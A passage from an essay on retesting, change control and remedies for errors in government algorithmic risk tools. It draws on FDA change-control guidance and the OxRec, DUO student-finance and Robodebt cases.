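The testers should be independent of the developers and have access to the code. In less than a year, outside inspectors found errors that the probation services had missed for seven years. They also used the software's version history to establish that the errors dated from the launch, which matters when an agency has to work out whom a fault affected.

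Finally, the agency should publish its decision to keep, change, restrict or stop the system, along with the criteria, the results and the name of the official responsible. A fraud department can reasonably keep some of the model's inputs secret, but publishing error rates would give fraudsters little help.

### Agreeing changes in advance

Some changes are predictable enough to plan for. A benefits office may know that it will retrain its model every spring, and arguing about the test from scratch each time would be wasteful. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a procedure for planned changes to AI medical devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The maker can submit a plan for future changes when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application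 for each one.

The plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes, and the second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each one. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The engineering firm StarFish Medical describes an example from the guidance, a hospital monitor that warns staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The maker may retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a margin set in advance.

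In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA recommends several safeguards that would suit a benefits office or a court. Developers should have no access to the test data while they are changing the model. If the maker plans to use the same test data more than once, it should explain how it will stop developers from learning too much about those data from earlier results.

The maker also compares each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Suppose the monitor originally detects 95% of emergencies, and each update may lose up to 1 percentage point. If the maker compared each update only with the previous version, five updates could lower detection to 90% without breaking the rule. Comparing each update with the original prevents this.

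If a change fails its test, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. The maker can repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. It can't simply relax the criteria, because changing an authorised plan generally requires a new FDA review.

A benefits office could adopt a similar plan for yearly retraining. The plan might allow new weights for the same questions and benefit, provided the retrained model is tested on 2,000 recent cases that an audit team withholds from the developers. A new question, a new benefit or a looser pass mark would fall outside the plan and require a full revalidation. The office would need an outside body to approve the plan, since it has no equivalent of the FDA.

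These plans supplement triggers but can't replace them, because they cover only changes the maker chooses to make, not changes in the patients.

### People already affected

If a retest confirms a fault, the agency has to decide which past decisions to reopen. The case for reopening is strongest where the fault could have changed the outcome and the harm is continuing, such as a prison term or a debt that someone is still repaying. Harm that has ended may still call for compensation. Reopening is harder to justify when the error favoured the person. Most of OxRec's category errors put people in too low a risk category, and lengthening their sentences now would punish them for the state's mistake.

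To find the people affected, the agency needs to know when the fault began. Version records can show this for a coding error. Drift has no clear starting point, so the agency should go back to the last test the model passed. It can then rerun people's stored answers through a corrected version, list everyone whose category changes, and deal first with those who are in custody or have lost their income.

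The Dutch government has declined to do this for OxRec. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid argues that probation advice always rests on human judgement, which can't be reconstructed afterwards, so nobody can establish whether correct scores would have changed the advice. The inspectors didn't investigate that question. The argument is sound, but the services don't need to reconstruct the old judgement. They have collected OxRec data since 2018, so they could probably recalculate the scores, identify people still in prison or under supervision whose risk OxRec overstated, and have another employee write new advice.

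Sometimes an agency can't tell which of its decisions were wrong. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a risk profile to choose which students' homes to inspect for grant fraud. The profile disproportionately selected students with a migration background, and later stages of the process widened the disparity. Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024) reports that DUO accused nearly 10,000 students between 2012 and 2023.

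The government decided to repay all the fines and reclaimed grants. Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation* reports a further offer of €2,000 to each of the students it repays, and €500 to each of about 12,000 others whom inspectors visited without financial consequences. Students who think they lost more can ask for an individual assessment. Some of the money will go to people who did commit fraud. The minister accepts this because the discrimination made the evidence against them unlawful. Flat payments are less precise than individual ones but much quicker to make. Even so, the scheme may take until 2030, and half of its €80 million budget is for administration.

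The longer a fault runs, the more it costs to correct. Robodebt's victims won a A$112 million settlement in 2021 (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval (TRT World, *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, 2025). Both sums are in addition to refunds. Australia also has to recalculate a much larger set of unlawful welfare debts, worth A$4.31 billion and affecting almost 3 million people. University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) reports that people had already repaid about 91% of that money.

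People need to know about a fault before they can challenge its effects. The agency should write to everyone on its list, explain what went wrong and which decision it may have affected, and say what it will do and by when. It should pay refunds without waiting for people to apply. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years*, DUO's letters told students that repayment might take several years but did not mention the discrimination. A student who read only that letter would have had little reason to consider claiming more than the refund.

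Poor records can leave people without a letter. DUO had also inspected about 4,000 student homes in pilot schemes between 2009 and 2012, and about 1,000 of the students are thought to have had their grants reduced. DUO can't reliably identify them, so they have to come forward. An agency should keep each person's inputs, score, model version and decision for at least as long as the decision can affect them.

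### How these arrangements fail

| Failure | Sign in the record | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Officials loosen the threshold after an alarm | The new threshold is dated after the alarm | Keep the old threshold until the retest is over |
| Testers repeat the test until the model passes | There are more test runs than reports | Register every test before running it |
| Staff ignore alarms | Alarms stay open, or staff close them without giving a reason | Have a named official sign off each one by a deadline |
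| The agency retrains instead of retesting | The model in use is newer than its last test | Block the release of untested versions |
| The vendor withholds data | The only evidence is the vendor's own summary | Put access and testing rights in the contract |

Agencies rarely publish their thresholds, so outsiders can rarely tell when one has been loosened. They can sometimes see when an agency scales back a promised remedy. The Justice Department, for example, revised the first yearly review of PATTERN to promise far fewer reassessments, and readers could judge its reason because both versions were public. A signed and dated decision record would allow the same check on a threshold.

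Repeating a test gives a bad model more chances to pass by luck. Under the 2,000-case rule, a model that wrongly stops payments to 1% of eligible claimants has about a 4% chance of passing a single test. If testers draw five separate samples and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 18%. The FDA's rule on repeat tests is a good safeguard against this, as long as someone other than the developer decides whether the first failure had an unrelated cause.

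Most of the retests a sensitive trigger sets off will find nothing wrong, which makes its alarms tempting to ignore. A quick first check, such as looking for blank fields or rescoring ten cases by hand, gives staff a useful way to respond to each alarm, but it shouldn't replace the full retest.

People also ignore warnings for other reasons. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could act as a substitute for ethnicity. The probation services replied that the tool didn't ask about ethnicity, and the minister told parliament that the score reflected socioeconomic status. Neither reply addressed his objection that the score and ethnicity are linked. The services added that the score changed the predicted probability by only 0 to 2% on average. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid points out that such a small effect suggests the score adds little to the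 tool's quality, which makes it harder to justify keeping. Five years after the warning, the services still had not tested for discrimination.

OxRec is also close to an example of an adjustment treated as a retest. When the developer found that the tool overstated risk in the Netherlands, it lowered everyone's scores in the same way. The services then used the adjusted version for years without periodic validation. The adjustment corrected the average but kept the Swedish weights, and it could not fix errors in the installed software.

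If a vendor won't share its code or data, OMB requires the agency to test the system in other ways before launch, such as sending it test cases and observing the results, or giving the vendor evaluation data to run. Sending test cases is better because the agency sees every answer for itself. The agency can submit past cases whose outcomes it knows, or records for pairs of invented people who differ in one respect. If the vendor has to run the test, the agency should withhold the outcomes and calculate the error rates itself from the vendor's raw scores.
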